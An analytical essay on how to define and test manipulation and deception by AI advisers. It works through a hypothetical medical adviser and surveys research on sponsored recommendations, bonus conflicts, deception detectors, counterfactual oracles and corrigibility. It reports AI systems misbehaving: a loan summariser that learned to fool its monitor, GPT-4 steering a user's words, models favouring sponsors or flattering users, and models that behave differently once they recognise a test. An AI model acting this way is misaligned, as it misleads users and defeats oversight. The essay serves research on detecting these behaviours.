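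In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that this was a good choice. If the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then towards "banana".

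The test gives an absurd answer in one translation case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was certain, a naive reading is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as the driver didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the new sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Either way, the sentence did more than fix the outcome. Adding a line to a prompt can't make a user know something, whereas an experimenter can move a coin in a video game without changing anything else.

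### Reflexes, role-play and chance

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think this problem is general. They show that a prompt can appear to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. Models also role-play readily, and it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to mislead anyone. The same could apply to the banana game.

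Smith and colleagues also separate reflexes from plans. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. The MONA paper reports an experiment that raises the same question. An AI summarised loan applications, and its training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning them. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which fooled the monitor. Because the task was so narrow, Smith and colleagues guess that the AI had learned a habit and wasn't planning to hide anything.

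The more recent *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports experiments on two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It begins with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the machine will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit, but the denial has nothing to do with the trade. A language model also picks its words partly by chance, based on scores it gives to the possible next words. It can therefore produce a lie even when its scores strongly favour the truth, so Shkolnikov recommends looking at the scores.

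Preferring a false answer isn't enough either, because the preference may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. In Shkolnikov's guessing-game and stock-trading experiments, behaviour that looked deceptive sometimes arose without any mechanism aimed at misleading the recipient. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for the deceptive answer. That is much closer to evidence of intent, since a model that lies to mislead should adjust to what the recipient already knows. Shkolnikov adds that this doesn't show the model's goal was its own, because the goal may have come from a prompt or the training data.

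It is also hard to tell why an AI fails a behavioural test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal. The study changes the layout without making the task harder, and also looks for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. It warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks ability, not because it lacks a goal. Similarly, an adviser that repeats a message after the outcome is certain may not have understood that anything changed.

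*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calculates an "intention quotient". It draws a conclusion only if the system had enough control over what happened and the quotient is clearly high or clearly low. Otherwise, it generates more counterfactual scenarios and averages over them. This is more cautious than always giving a yes-or-no verdict, but someone still has to set the thresholds.

### From intent to deception

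Researchers define deception even less consistently than one might expect. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition. In causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker, Sahbane and colleagues use a definition built on intent. One agent deceives another about a claim if:

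1. it intentionally causes the other's decision;
2. the other believes the claim, and the claim is false; and
3. it doesn't believe the claim itself.

They infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false.

In their game from the previous section, a player who may be weak learns to bluff by always defending. If the opponent were certain not to attack when the player was weak, the honest policy would average 3 points, more than bluffing earns, so the bluffing player intends to prevent that attack. The opponent believes that the player is strong, because it holds off as it would if it had observed strength, and it would attack if it had observed weakness. The player doesn't count as believing this, because it defends whether it is strong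 or weak. When the player is weak, all three conditions hold.

In our patient example, this definition doesn't apply to an adviser that misreads a test, because that adviser believes what it reports, but it does apply to one that recommends surgery to everybody, whatever the test shows. The second adviser would act the same if the claim were false, so it doesn't count as believing it.

The definition is less convincing for the adviser who favours operations. A patient who knows its policy correctly thinks there is a 50% chance that the operation is better, and has the operation. They act exactly as they would if they had seen a test result favouring it, so under the behavioural definition they count as fully believing that the operation is better. For the 30 patients who need the drug, that belief is false, so the adviser counts as deceiving them. Many people would agree that it does, but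 this result depends on treating a 50% belief as a full belief.

Luck also affects whether an AI counts as deceptive. Suppose an AI adviser doesn't know which treatment is better, and picks out the findings that favour surgery. It deceives the patients for whom the drug turns out to be better, but not the others, although it acted the same way towards all of them. *AI Deception* (2025) avoids this with a functional definition, under which the belief a message produces has to differ from the AI's own belief but doesn't have to be false. The definition also leaves out intention. A message is deceptive if it systematically causes such beliefs and they lead people to act in ways that benefit the AI.

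### Intending to inform

An honest adviser also intends to change what people believe. Suppose its score is the number of patients in 100 who get the better treatment. It scores 100 by reporting every result and 70 by staying silent. If the 30 patients who need surgery were certain to have it, staying silent would also score 100, so the adviser intends those 30 operations and the beliefs that lead to them. The maths software from earlier sections also intends to change what people believe.

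A defender of intent could reply that we should look at the circumstances in which each adviser intends surgery. The honest adviser intends it only for patients who need it, while the adviser who favours operations also intends it, compared with silence, for 30 others. But we can't judge from intent alone which pattern is better, because we also have to know who needs surgery. It isn't enough for an AI's intentions to follow the facts either, because the spy also intends the submarines to go east exactly when the mines are in the east.

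## Whether the message would differ if the AI had no stake

The honest adviser and the one that favours operations both intend to change what patients believe, but only the second would change its advice if the clinic stopped rewarding it for operations. People often judge human experts this way. A patient who learns that a surgeon earns a fee for each operation may wonder whether a surgeon on a fixed salary would give the same advice. Carroll and colleagues note that some definitions of manipulation between people require the manipulator to benefit. We can turn that idea into a test by keeping the facts the same, changing what the AI gains from the patient's decision, and checking whether its message changes.

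### A policy with two inputs

For this test, the AI's policy takes two inputs and returns a message:

message = π(f, s)

Here f stands for the facts, meaning everything the adviser knows that bears on the patient's choice, and s is the stake, meaning what the AI (or whoever it works for) gains or loses from that choice. The policy passes if

π(f, s) = π(f, s₀) for every f and every s

where s₀ is a reference stake, such as no commission. A message that meets this condition is stake-independent.

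A language model can answer the same question differently even when its stake hasn't changed. The tester therefore has to compare probabilities, which also gives a graded score:

stake effect for facts f = ½ × sum over messages of |P(message | f, s) − P(message | f, s₀)|

The score is 0 if the AI sends each message with the same probability under both stakes, and 1 if it never sends a message under one stake that it sends under the other. With only two possible messages, the score is the difference in how often the AI sends one of them under the two stakes.

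The tester also has to decide which replies count as the same message. If the tester compares exact wording, almost any two long replies will differ, whatever the stakes. If the tester compares only the recommended treatment, the test will miss an adviser that recommends the drug either way but spends three paragraphs on the drug's side effects when it earns money from operations. Comparing both the recommendation and the findings each reply mentions is a reasonable compromise.

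### Favourable cases hide the steering

Suppose the adviser reports every result when it earns no commission, but favours operations when it earns a commission on each one.

| Test result | Patients | Operations recommended, unpaid | Operations recommended, paid | Stake effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation better | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Drug better | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.43 |
| All patients | 100 | 30 | 60 | 0.30 |

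The paid and unpaid advisers say the same thing to every patient for whom the operation is better. When the drug is better, the paid adviser still recommends the operation in 3 cases out of 7. A clinic that demonstrated its adviser only on patients who needed the operation would therefore find no effect from the stake, without falsifying anything.

Adding a few unfavourable cases may not be enough. If the tester includes three patients who need the drug, the paid adviser has a 19% chance of giving all three the right advice. With ten such patients, the chance is below 0.4%. But an adviser that misleads only one in 20 of these patients would make no mistakes in ten cases 60% of the time. Testers should also include close calls, since a small commission might affect the advice only where the evidence is nearly balanced.

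A test that used only cases where the sponsored option is not the best one would never check whether the adviser can recommend that option for good reasons. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which simulates a shopping assistant whose platform benefits from one product, includes cases where the sponsored product is the best option.

### Honest answers pass, and concealment doesn't

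The test avoids the main problem with using silence as the baseline. The honest adviser scored 30 points of influence compared with silence, but its stake effect is 0, because it would send the same reports without a commission.

The test can also detect an adviser that withholds information. The adviser that concealed results from 24 naive patients had no measured influence when the baseline was silence, but an unpaid version that reported every result would send those patients a different message.

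Changing the stake also separates advisers that the behavioural test for intent does not. In that test, an experimenter makes the operation certain and watches whether the adviser still argues for it. Both the honest adviser and the one who favours operations might stop, the first because a patient who will have the right operation anyway no longer needs the result to choose it, and the second because it has nothing more to gain. If the experimenter instead removes the commission and leaves the patient's decision open, the honest adviser carries on as before, while the other stops recommending surgery to people who need the drug.

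However, the test compares messages, not their effects on people. Suppose the honest adviser starts earning a commission but still reports every result truthfully. Patients who know about the commission but can't see the adviser's policy may assume that the adviser now favours operations. If so, when they read "have the operation", they put the chance that they need it at 50%, not 100%. A patient who wants to be at least 60% sure before having an operation will then take the drug instead. The adviser passes the test because the messages haven't changed, but the commission has led this patient to choose the wrong treatment.

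### Why would an indifferent adviser say anything?

An adviser with no stake at all gets the same score whatever it says and whatever the patient does, so accurate reports, silence and lies are all optimal policies. The tester therefore has to give this adviser some other motive, and the stake effect depends on which motive the tester chooses.

| Unpaid adviser's motive | What it recommends | Patients who get different advice from the paid adviser |
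|---|---|---|
| None, and it happens to stay silent | Nothing | 100 |
| Being right about the better treatment | Operation to 30, drug to 70 | 30 |
| Saving an insurer the cost of surgery | Drug to everyone | 60 |
| The same commission from another clinic | Operation to 60, drug to 40 | 0 |

Accuracy is the obvious reference motive for a medical adviser. With a single conclusive test, an adviser that wants the patient to know the truth acts the same as one that discloses everything, so this motive gives the same baseline as full disclosure. It also has the same weakness, because an accurate adviser still has to choose which findings to mention.

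An unhelpful AI that always replies "ask a doctor" also passes the test, because its stake effect is 0 no matter what it is paid. The test must therefore also require that the message change when the facts change in ways that matter to the patient.

*Resist and Update* measures both conditions, although the incentive in its experiments is pressure from a user, not money. The researchers gave language models questions for which they knew the correct probabilities, then had a user disagree with the model's answer. Whether a disagreement counted as evidence depended on how reliable the prompt said the user was. Pressure alone changed the answer 77% of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters and 91% of the time in one with 3 billion, while changes of style or of the user's prestige never did. Real evidence changed the answer 98% of the time in the larger model and 92% in the smaller one.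 The larger model also changed its answer 54% of the time when the prompt described the user as no more reliable than chance.

Measuring only resistance would have been misleading, because a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted phrasings it hadn't seen in training, but it updated on real evidence just 1% of the time. The researchers' own method, which compares the model with itself on a prompt without the pressure, scored 100% on both measures in the main test. A version that answers without this comparison resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time.

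### Bonuses, sponsors and advertisements

Several experiments give a language model a commercial reason to favour one answer. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), the model advises on a decision that affects an executive's bonus. In one trial, the CEO earns the bonus if operating income reaches $9.8 million. The forecast is $9.77 million, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 that quarter, enough to pass the target. The model's private reasoning included all this, along with the need to be objective. Its argument for cancelling was that the company couldn't recover the $525,000 already spent and would get a better short-term return from proven products.

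A model might give the same advice whoever has a bonus at stake, because it is generally cautious about investment. *Loyalty Capture* uses two comparisons to separate this caution from the influence of the bonus. One changes who benefits, and the other makes the conflict of interest explicit. These comparisons can show that the bonus affects the advice, but not that a model privately recognised a conflict and then hid it. Models can also state the bonus openly and treat earning it as a business reason.

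A test that varies a sponsor's payment can miss steering that happens before the recommendation. The assistant in *Selective Elicitation* can ask about a feature where the sponsored product does well instead of one the user cares about more. The user answers truthfully, and a recommender that faithfully follows those answers still picks the wrong product.

Suppose a patient would like to avoid taking pills for life, but mostly needs to avoid the six weeks off work that surgery would require. An adviser who earns a commission on operations asks only about the pills, hears that the patient would like to avoid them, and recommends surgery. An adviser with no commission who read the same conversation would recommend surgery too. So a tester who keeps the conversation fixed and removes the commission only at the end will find no effect. The comparison has to start before the first question, and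 the facts it uses have to include what the patient would have said if asked about work.

The study also tried a method that guarantees a limit on how much worse off a user can end up. The guarantee was correct within its own model, but the method amounted to little more than asking neutral questions, which already worked well. Someone still has to decide which questions are neutral. The products and users were simulated, so the results don't measure how much real shoppers lose.

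*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens long, to the user's prompt removed the sponsorship effect in every model, except that this protection didn't apply to harmful sponsored products. Comparing products side by side presumably leaves less room for selective emphasis. The effect of a sponsor therefore depends on how the user asks as well as on the model, so a single score for how much a stake affects a model could be misleading. Reproducing the earlier work also exposed three implementation errors that its written description hadn't ruled out, though the new study matched a central figure for GPT-3.5 to within four percentage points.

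A commercial stake can also change replies without steering anyone. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting chatbots to include advertisements in their answers lowered their scores by about 2% on some benchmarks. A tester who compared whole replies would count a slightly worse answer to a maths question as part of the effect of the stake.

### Bias that no longer depends on the stake

An AI can be biased and still pass this test. A model that recommends a painkiller only because it is famous will do so whether or not the manufacturer pays. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models recommending products favoured established brands, although they had been given no reason to. When two brands competed, authoritative-sounding marketing, including invented claims of clinical evidence, reliably overcame that preference. The study estimates that this language had as much effect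 as an extra 0.17 points on a product's rating.

Flattery can be independent of the AI's stake in the same way. If people rate flattering answers highly, training may produce an adviser that tells every patient their own idea is excellent, whatever commission it receives.

The test can also miss a stake that was built in during training. Suppose a clinic trains an adviser for months on a score that counts operations, and then a tester tells the finished adviser that it no longer earns a commission. If the adviser has learned to praise surgery in every conversation, it will keep doing so, and the test will give a stake effect of 0 although the commission caused the bias. To detect this, the tester would have to train two copies from the same starting point, one on operations and one on accuracy, and compare them. This would cost far more than changing a line in a prompt, and a company might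 not let an outsider do it.

A model that recognises the test can also behave as if it were unpaid until the test is over.

### Stakes that should affect the message

An AI that cares whether the patient recovers has a stake in the decision, and we want it to act on that stake. Without that concern, its messages might be worse, and the AI would then fail the strict test because its messages had changed. We could exclude stakes that coincide with the patient's interests, but then we need to know what those interests are, including how the patient weighs a long recovery against years of taking pills.

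Other people's interests can also shape an adviser's message. An adviser at a public hospital might recommend the cheaper of two equally good drugs because the savings pay for other patients' care. An adviser might urge someone with an infectious disease to stay at home, partly for the neighbours' sake. Many people would accept both messages, though neither adviser is thinking only of the patient. Adding "except for legitimate stakes" to the test would bring back "legitimate", the word the definition was supposed to explain.

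Stakes can also carry information. A clinic may offer a commission on operations because its surgeons have free time and could operate next week. An adviser that mentions surgery more often after the clinic introduces the commission might be responding to the money or to the shorter wait. A tester can separate the two by changing the commission while stating that the wait stays the same. Separating stake from information is harder in *Loyalty Capture*, where missing an income target might have consequences for the whole company as well as for the CEO. Changing the bonus but not the target would isolate the personal gain, though a model might reasonably infer that a target with a bonus attached matters more to the company.

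### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

A developer can also try to build an AI without the stake. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, for example, is a question-answering system that scores points only for answers that nobody reads.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the same causal graph. People read the answer in only one copy, and the score depends only on the other, so no path leads from the effects of a read answer to the score. According to the paper, this type of solution should work for many other incentive problems.

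If training a medical oracle means that 5 patients in 100 never see their answers, an average of 1.5 of those 5 will miss an operation they need, unless someone else tells them they need it. The design also works badly for questions whose answers depend on whether people read the oracle's reply. If a patient asks "Will I have had the operation by June?", the oracle predicts what will happen if the patient never sees its reply.

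Even if nobody reads an answer, a very capable system might influence people by some other route, such as through the computer that scores it, and nobody can inspect the answer for tricks without reading it. The developer also has to make sure that the system optimizes only its score on the current question. If it optimizes later scores too, it could use the answers people do read to make later questions easier.

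*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Users could ask it how likely an event is if its output has no effect, for example because someone immediately deletes it. The paper points out that this can fail when the imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, because the probability is then undefined and any answer could look valid. A system that had learned as a fixed fact that patients always read its advice would have no basis for predicting what happens when they don't.

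The paper also suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the first copy's prediction would be harmful. The second copy doesn't change the prediction. But if it mostly blocks bad news, a patient who receives no prediction can infer that the news was bad, just as Grossman's buyers infer that an unlabelled box is empty.

### Asking for approval of a different reply

Decoupled approval, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2020, is meant for cases where an AI gains by influencing whoever rates it. The AI draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and receives a rating for the other.

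Suppose patients rate an adviser's replies out of 10. With a clear head, they would give an honest reply 6 and a flattering one 4, but receiving a flattering reply makes them add 3 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, patients rate the reply they received, so the honest reply gets 6, the flattering one gets 4 + 3 = 7, and the adviser learns to flatter. Now suppose the adviser sends the patient one reply and asks for a rating of another. If it sends flattery half the time, patients add 1.5 points on average whichever reply they are rating. The honest reply gets 7.5 and the flattering one 5.5. Flattery now raises both ratings equally, so the adviser gains nothing by choosing it.

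This assumes that flattery adds the same amount to every rating and that the reply the patient rates doesn't itself sway them. For a chatbot, the second assumption is hard to meet because people have to read a reply to rate it. The developer could ask a doctor to rate the replies instead, since a doctor may be less swayed by flattery aimed at the patient. But the adviser would still have a reason to write whatever doctors generally like, even if it isn't best for this patient. Decoupling prevents the adviser from gaining when a reply it sends influences the rater, but it doesn't ensure that the rater's standards are right.

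### Rules against having an agenda

AI companies also write rules about stakes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits models from pursuing goals that their instructions don't entail, such as revenue for OpenAI. Neither developers nor users can override this rule. Another rule forbids a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", which can include selective emphasis, concealing relevant facts and refusing to discuss controversial topics. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rule on goals as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue, and says that the company's models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

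In one of the Spec's examples, a user who is short of money is thinking about upgrading from the free plan. They mostly want quick coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and mentions that the free one may be enough, while a bad reply tells them to upgrade. A tester could check for a stake effect by asking the same model the same question about another company's plans, with the same features and prices. The Spec illustrates its fairness rule with a similar comparison, in which a model should give the same proof the same mark whether the student is named Mike or Maria.

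The Spec doesn't require a model to give the same advice whether or not OpenAI has a stake, though. It tells models to avoid steering users towards paid options unless this clearly fits the user's goals, because of the potential conflict of interest. A model might recommend another company's paid plan when it is 60% sure that the plan suits the user, but recommend OpenAI's own only when it is 90% sure. When its confidence falls between those thresholds, its advice depends on OpenAI's stake, so it fails the test even though the difference works against OpenAI. A tester who thinks this caution is reasonable could count only the differences that favour whoever has the stake.

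The rule on revenue also covers only some stakes. It bars OpenAI's revenue from affecting the reply, but in another example the Acme store tells the assistant not to bring up other shops and to steer customers towards its own products, and the Spec treats following this instruction as correct. Customers probably expect a shop's assistant to favour the shop and can allow for it, but they may not expect the same from a health app whose developer earns money from a clinic. In an example where a developer has the assistant argue against affirmative action, the Spec acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

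On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around a set of core values, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Under one passage he quotes, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more carefully, but should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. An adviser with no commission could still break that rule by correctly predicting that a patient would agree to surgery after thinking it over, and booking the operation before the patient had done so.

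## Whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning

An adviser may frighten a patient into surgery or give good reasons for it, whether or not the adviser earns a commission. Many philosophers therefore define manipulation by how an influence works on a person's mind, regardless of what the influencer gains. The clearest case would be a message that flashed on a screen too briefly to notice and made people buy Coke without any reasoning on their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that subliminal messages probably don't work this way, and that a definition that requires a complete bypass of reasoning would exclude guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration.

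### Influence that people don't notice

A weaker requirement is that the influence escapes the person's attention. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of if they tried. The manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone thinks or feels to steer their decision towards the manipulator's own ends. Hiddenness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open.

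One of their cases is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the report, the company could tell when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure", and advertisers could target them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading. An advertisement sent this way might contain nothing false, and the teenager would know it was an advertisement but not why it appeared when it did.

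In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but explains its appeal. If people can see what a manipulator is doing, it is hard to say what is wrong when they go along willingly, and the influence looks like coercion when they go along unwillingly. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both cases.

But some manipulation is obvious. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a worker competing for a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and offers her drinks. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse, and she does. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines an equally open case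 in which an AI health assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells them to be ashamed of a meal they ordered.

Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious.

The definition also has to specify what is hidden. Klenk lists the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence was produced as possibilities. If hiding how the influence was produced is enough, an accurate AI-written reminder to take a pill is manipulative unless it says an AI wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their "full awareness or understanding". Taken literally, that covers a lot of good teaching, since few students know why one explanation worked on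 them and another didn't.

### Tricks, pressure and carelessness

Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, so his account covers open manipulation as well as hidden manipulation. It is hard to say how much engagement is sufficient, because many harmless influences do little to engage deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer almost no information about how the candidate usually dresses. We could treat some emotional responses as part of good reasoning, but then we would have to decide which ones, and that is close to the original question of which influences bypass reasoning.

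Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of ideals for belief, attention and emotion. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. This explains what is wrong with an AI that tells a patient at length about the few people who died while taking a drug. The patient has only true beliefs but pays too much attention to the deaths.

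Philosophers who hold views like this disagree about whose ideals count. If the manipulator's ideals count, as Noggle suggested in 1996, the father may not be manipulating his daughter, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty. To apply this version to an AI, we would have to find out which emotions the AI considers appropriate. Others use an objective standard, which someone has to set.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out plain pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best option, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A definition can cover both trickery and pressure by joining them with an "or", as Kenton and colleagues did for language agents, but this doesn't explain what they have in common.

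Noggle's more recent answer is that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. This account of pressure may not fit the doctor's patient. If they value a good relationship with the doctor more than the choice of drug, they may judge it best to take the drug.

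Klenk looks at the influencer instead and defines manipulation as careless influence, in which someone uses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This definition suits AI systems well, because training can make a system careless without making it hostile. An adviser that gets a point for each operation will learn whatever wording produces operations, whether or not it gives patients a reason to have one.

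### Taking someone's word for it

Honest advice creates a problem for every account of manipulation that depends on deliberation. Most patients can't check a test result, so when an honest adviser tells them the test favours surgery, they believe it because they trust the adviser, without weighing the evidence. If manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation about the matter in hand, ordinary medical advice counts as manipulation.

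The reply that the patient has already deliberated about whom to trust covers only some patients, since many people ask whichever assistant came with their phone. We could also accept trust that would have been justified if the patient had thought about it. But the trust would then be acceptable because the adviser is reliable, which is a fact about the adviser, not about the patient's reasoning.

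On Klenk's account, it matters whether the adviser takes care to give the patient a real reason. The honest adviser does take this care, since it tells the patient that the test favours surgery because that is true, even if the patient can't inspect the reason. A careless adviser might send the same sentence to a similar patient, who might have the same thoughts on reading it, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by studying the patients' reasoning.

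### Would the message work on someone without the weakness?

To make "bypassing" precise enough to test, we can ask what would happen if the person lacked the weakness that a message exploits. Ward and colleagues construct such a person for their watch-time recommender, a viewer who watches only what matches their taste and is immune to addictive content. They do this to illustrate what an intervention is, and don't propose it as a test of manipulation, but it can serve as one:

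effect of the weakness = share of real people who make the choice − share who would make it without the weakness

For a policy that shows everyone addictive content, the share who watch falls from 100% to 0%, so the effect is 100 percentage points. For a policy that matches each viewer's taste, the share stays at 100%, so the effect is 0. Intent alone couldn't distinguish these two policies.

To apply this to the patient example, suppose that one adviser ignores the test result and tells stories that frighten 50 out of 100 patients into surgery. A second adviser recommends surgery to everyone, and its patients wrongly believe that it reports every result. We replace the real patients with people who give each message as much weight as the adviser's policy justifies and feel only as much fear as the facts warrant.

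| What the adviser does | Real patients who have the operation | Replacement patients who have it | Effect of the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every result | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Favours operations, and patients know its policy | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Recommends surgery to everyone, and patients trust it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tells frightening stories | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The last two advisers fail, as most people would want. The second passes, because its patients had no weakness to remove.

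Ward and colleagues could describe the immune viewer in one line because they had also invented the ordinary viewer. Describing an immune version of real people is harder. Patients immune to wording would make the same choice whether they heard the survival rate or the death rate, but someone has to estimate how many of them would choose surgery.

When the weakness is temporary, a tester can observe the same person with and without it. In the Facebook case, the natural comparison is the same teenager on a better day. Similarly, a clinic could check whether its adviser persuades more patients to have surgery by raising it at three in the morning, when they are in pain, than by raising it the next afternoon.

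### Does the choice still depend on what the person wants?

A second test is whether the person's goals still affect what they choose, regardless of how the message works. The alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested it in forum comments and then in a post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). Someone persuaded by honest arguments buys red shoes if they like red and blue shoes if they like blue. Turner calls it manipulation if they would end up with red shoes whatever their goals were.

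The post includes a small model in which a person and an AI choose the colour of a room. If the AI persuades, it can override the person's half-hearted attempt to paint the room another colour, but not a firm decision to do so. If the AI manipulates, it has the same chance of getting its colour whatever the person does. The model assumes this difference between persuasion and manipulation, so it can't help anyone recognise manipulation in a conversation.

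Turner's post is mainly about corrigibility, or how far people can correct an AI. It measures corrigibility by how much a person's strategy could reveal about the AI's eventual policy. An AI that talks everyone into the same correction scores low.

We could use this measure to ask how much patients' choices reveal about what they want, but it has the same fault as the earlier check on whether the outcome depends on the person. Even patients who dread surgery and want to be 80% sure first will agree to it after a conclusive result, so the honest adviser scores worse than the one who favours operations.

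The truth can also leave people with only one sensible choice. Someone responded to an earlier version of Turner's test with the example of a shop assistant who truthfully says that only blue shoes are in stock.

Turner has a more useful version, in which manipulation makes someone less able to achieve a wide range of goals and honest persuasion doesn't. "Less able" needs a comparison, and having no AI is the obvious one. Suppose a missed operation costs every patient 1 point. An unnecessary operation also costs 1 point for ordinary patients, but 4 points for those who dread surgery, which is why they want to be 80% sure. These are the total costs for 100 patients of each kind:

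| What the adviser does | Cost to ordinary patients | Cost to patients who dread surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Reports every result | 0 | 0 |
| Favours operations, and patients know its policy | 30 | 30 |
| Favours operations, and patients trust it | 30 | 120 |
| Recommends surgery to everyone, and patients trust it | 70 | 280 |

This version identifies the two advisers who abuse trust and clears the honest one. In the fourth row, the harm appears only for patients with a different goal, so testing several goals is worthwhile. The adviser in the third row passes again, because messages from a known policy can't leave someone who reasons correctly worse off on average, whatever their goal.

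Turner considers what people could achieve using strategies within their abilities, and says persuasion doesn't count against an AI because people could ignore it if they tried. The verdict on the fourth adviser therefore depends on whether its trusting patients could have been sceptical.

### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A third test is whether the influence still works once the person is told how it works. The nearest philosophical source is Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks someone has been manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

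The adviser that recommends surgery to everyone fails. Once patients learn that it gives the same advice whatever the test shows, their belief returns to 0.3 and they all take the drug. The honest adviser passes, because learning that it reports every result gives patients more reason to believe it. The adviser that favours operations also passes, because its patients already know its policy and 60 of them still have the operation.

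We can't tell whether the frightening stories would pass the test. Some patients might discount the stories after learning why the adviser chose them, but others might remain too frightened to, just as horror films scare audiences who know the makers want to scare them. Open pressure passes easily, because the daughter and the recovering alcoholic already knew everything there was to disclose.

Some harmless influences bypass a person's reasoning. A nurse who tells a child to look at a bird outside the window just before an injection relies on the child not knowing the reason for the request. To show that hidden influence isn't always manipulative, Klenk gives a related example of a patient who doesn't notice what a nurse is doing during an operation.

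Someone also has to write the disclosure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that exposes a model's manipulative tactics to its users. Such an interface could tell a patient that a message appeals to fear, that the adviser earns money from surgery, or that the message leaves out a test result. The patient might ignore the first disclosure, distrust good advice because of the second, and ask for the result because of the third. Whether an influence survives disclosure therefore depends on what the person is told, and a tester who wants an adviser to pass can choose the mildest wording.

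### Steering someone who reasons perfectly

The adviser who favours operations passes all three tests, although 30 of its patients have surgery they don't need. It has a conclusive result but sends the patients a vaguer message, from which they correctly infer a 50% chance of needing the operation. The adviser steers them without bypassing their reasoning, since its plan works only if they draw the right conclusion from the message.

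One could argue that this adviser isn't manipulating anyone, because its patients know how far to trust its advice and do no worse than they would without it. That seems reasonable for a salesman whose customers can go elsewhere, but less convincing when the adviser is the only source of a patient's own test result.

The other response is to drop the requirement that manipulation bypass reasoning. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and says that this needn't bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. For Massimo Renzo, manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Whether either definition covers our adviser depends on which reasons we mean. Given the evidence the patients have, a 50% chance is reason enough for surgery, so they all act as they have reason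 to. Given the test result, 30 of them had reason to take the drug. To call this manipulation, then, we have to judge the patients by information the adviser withheld, which is the same comparison that a full-disclosure baseline makes.

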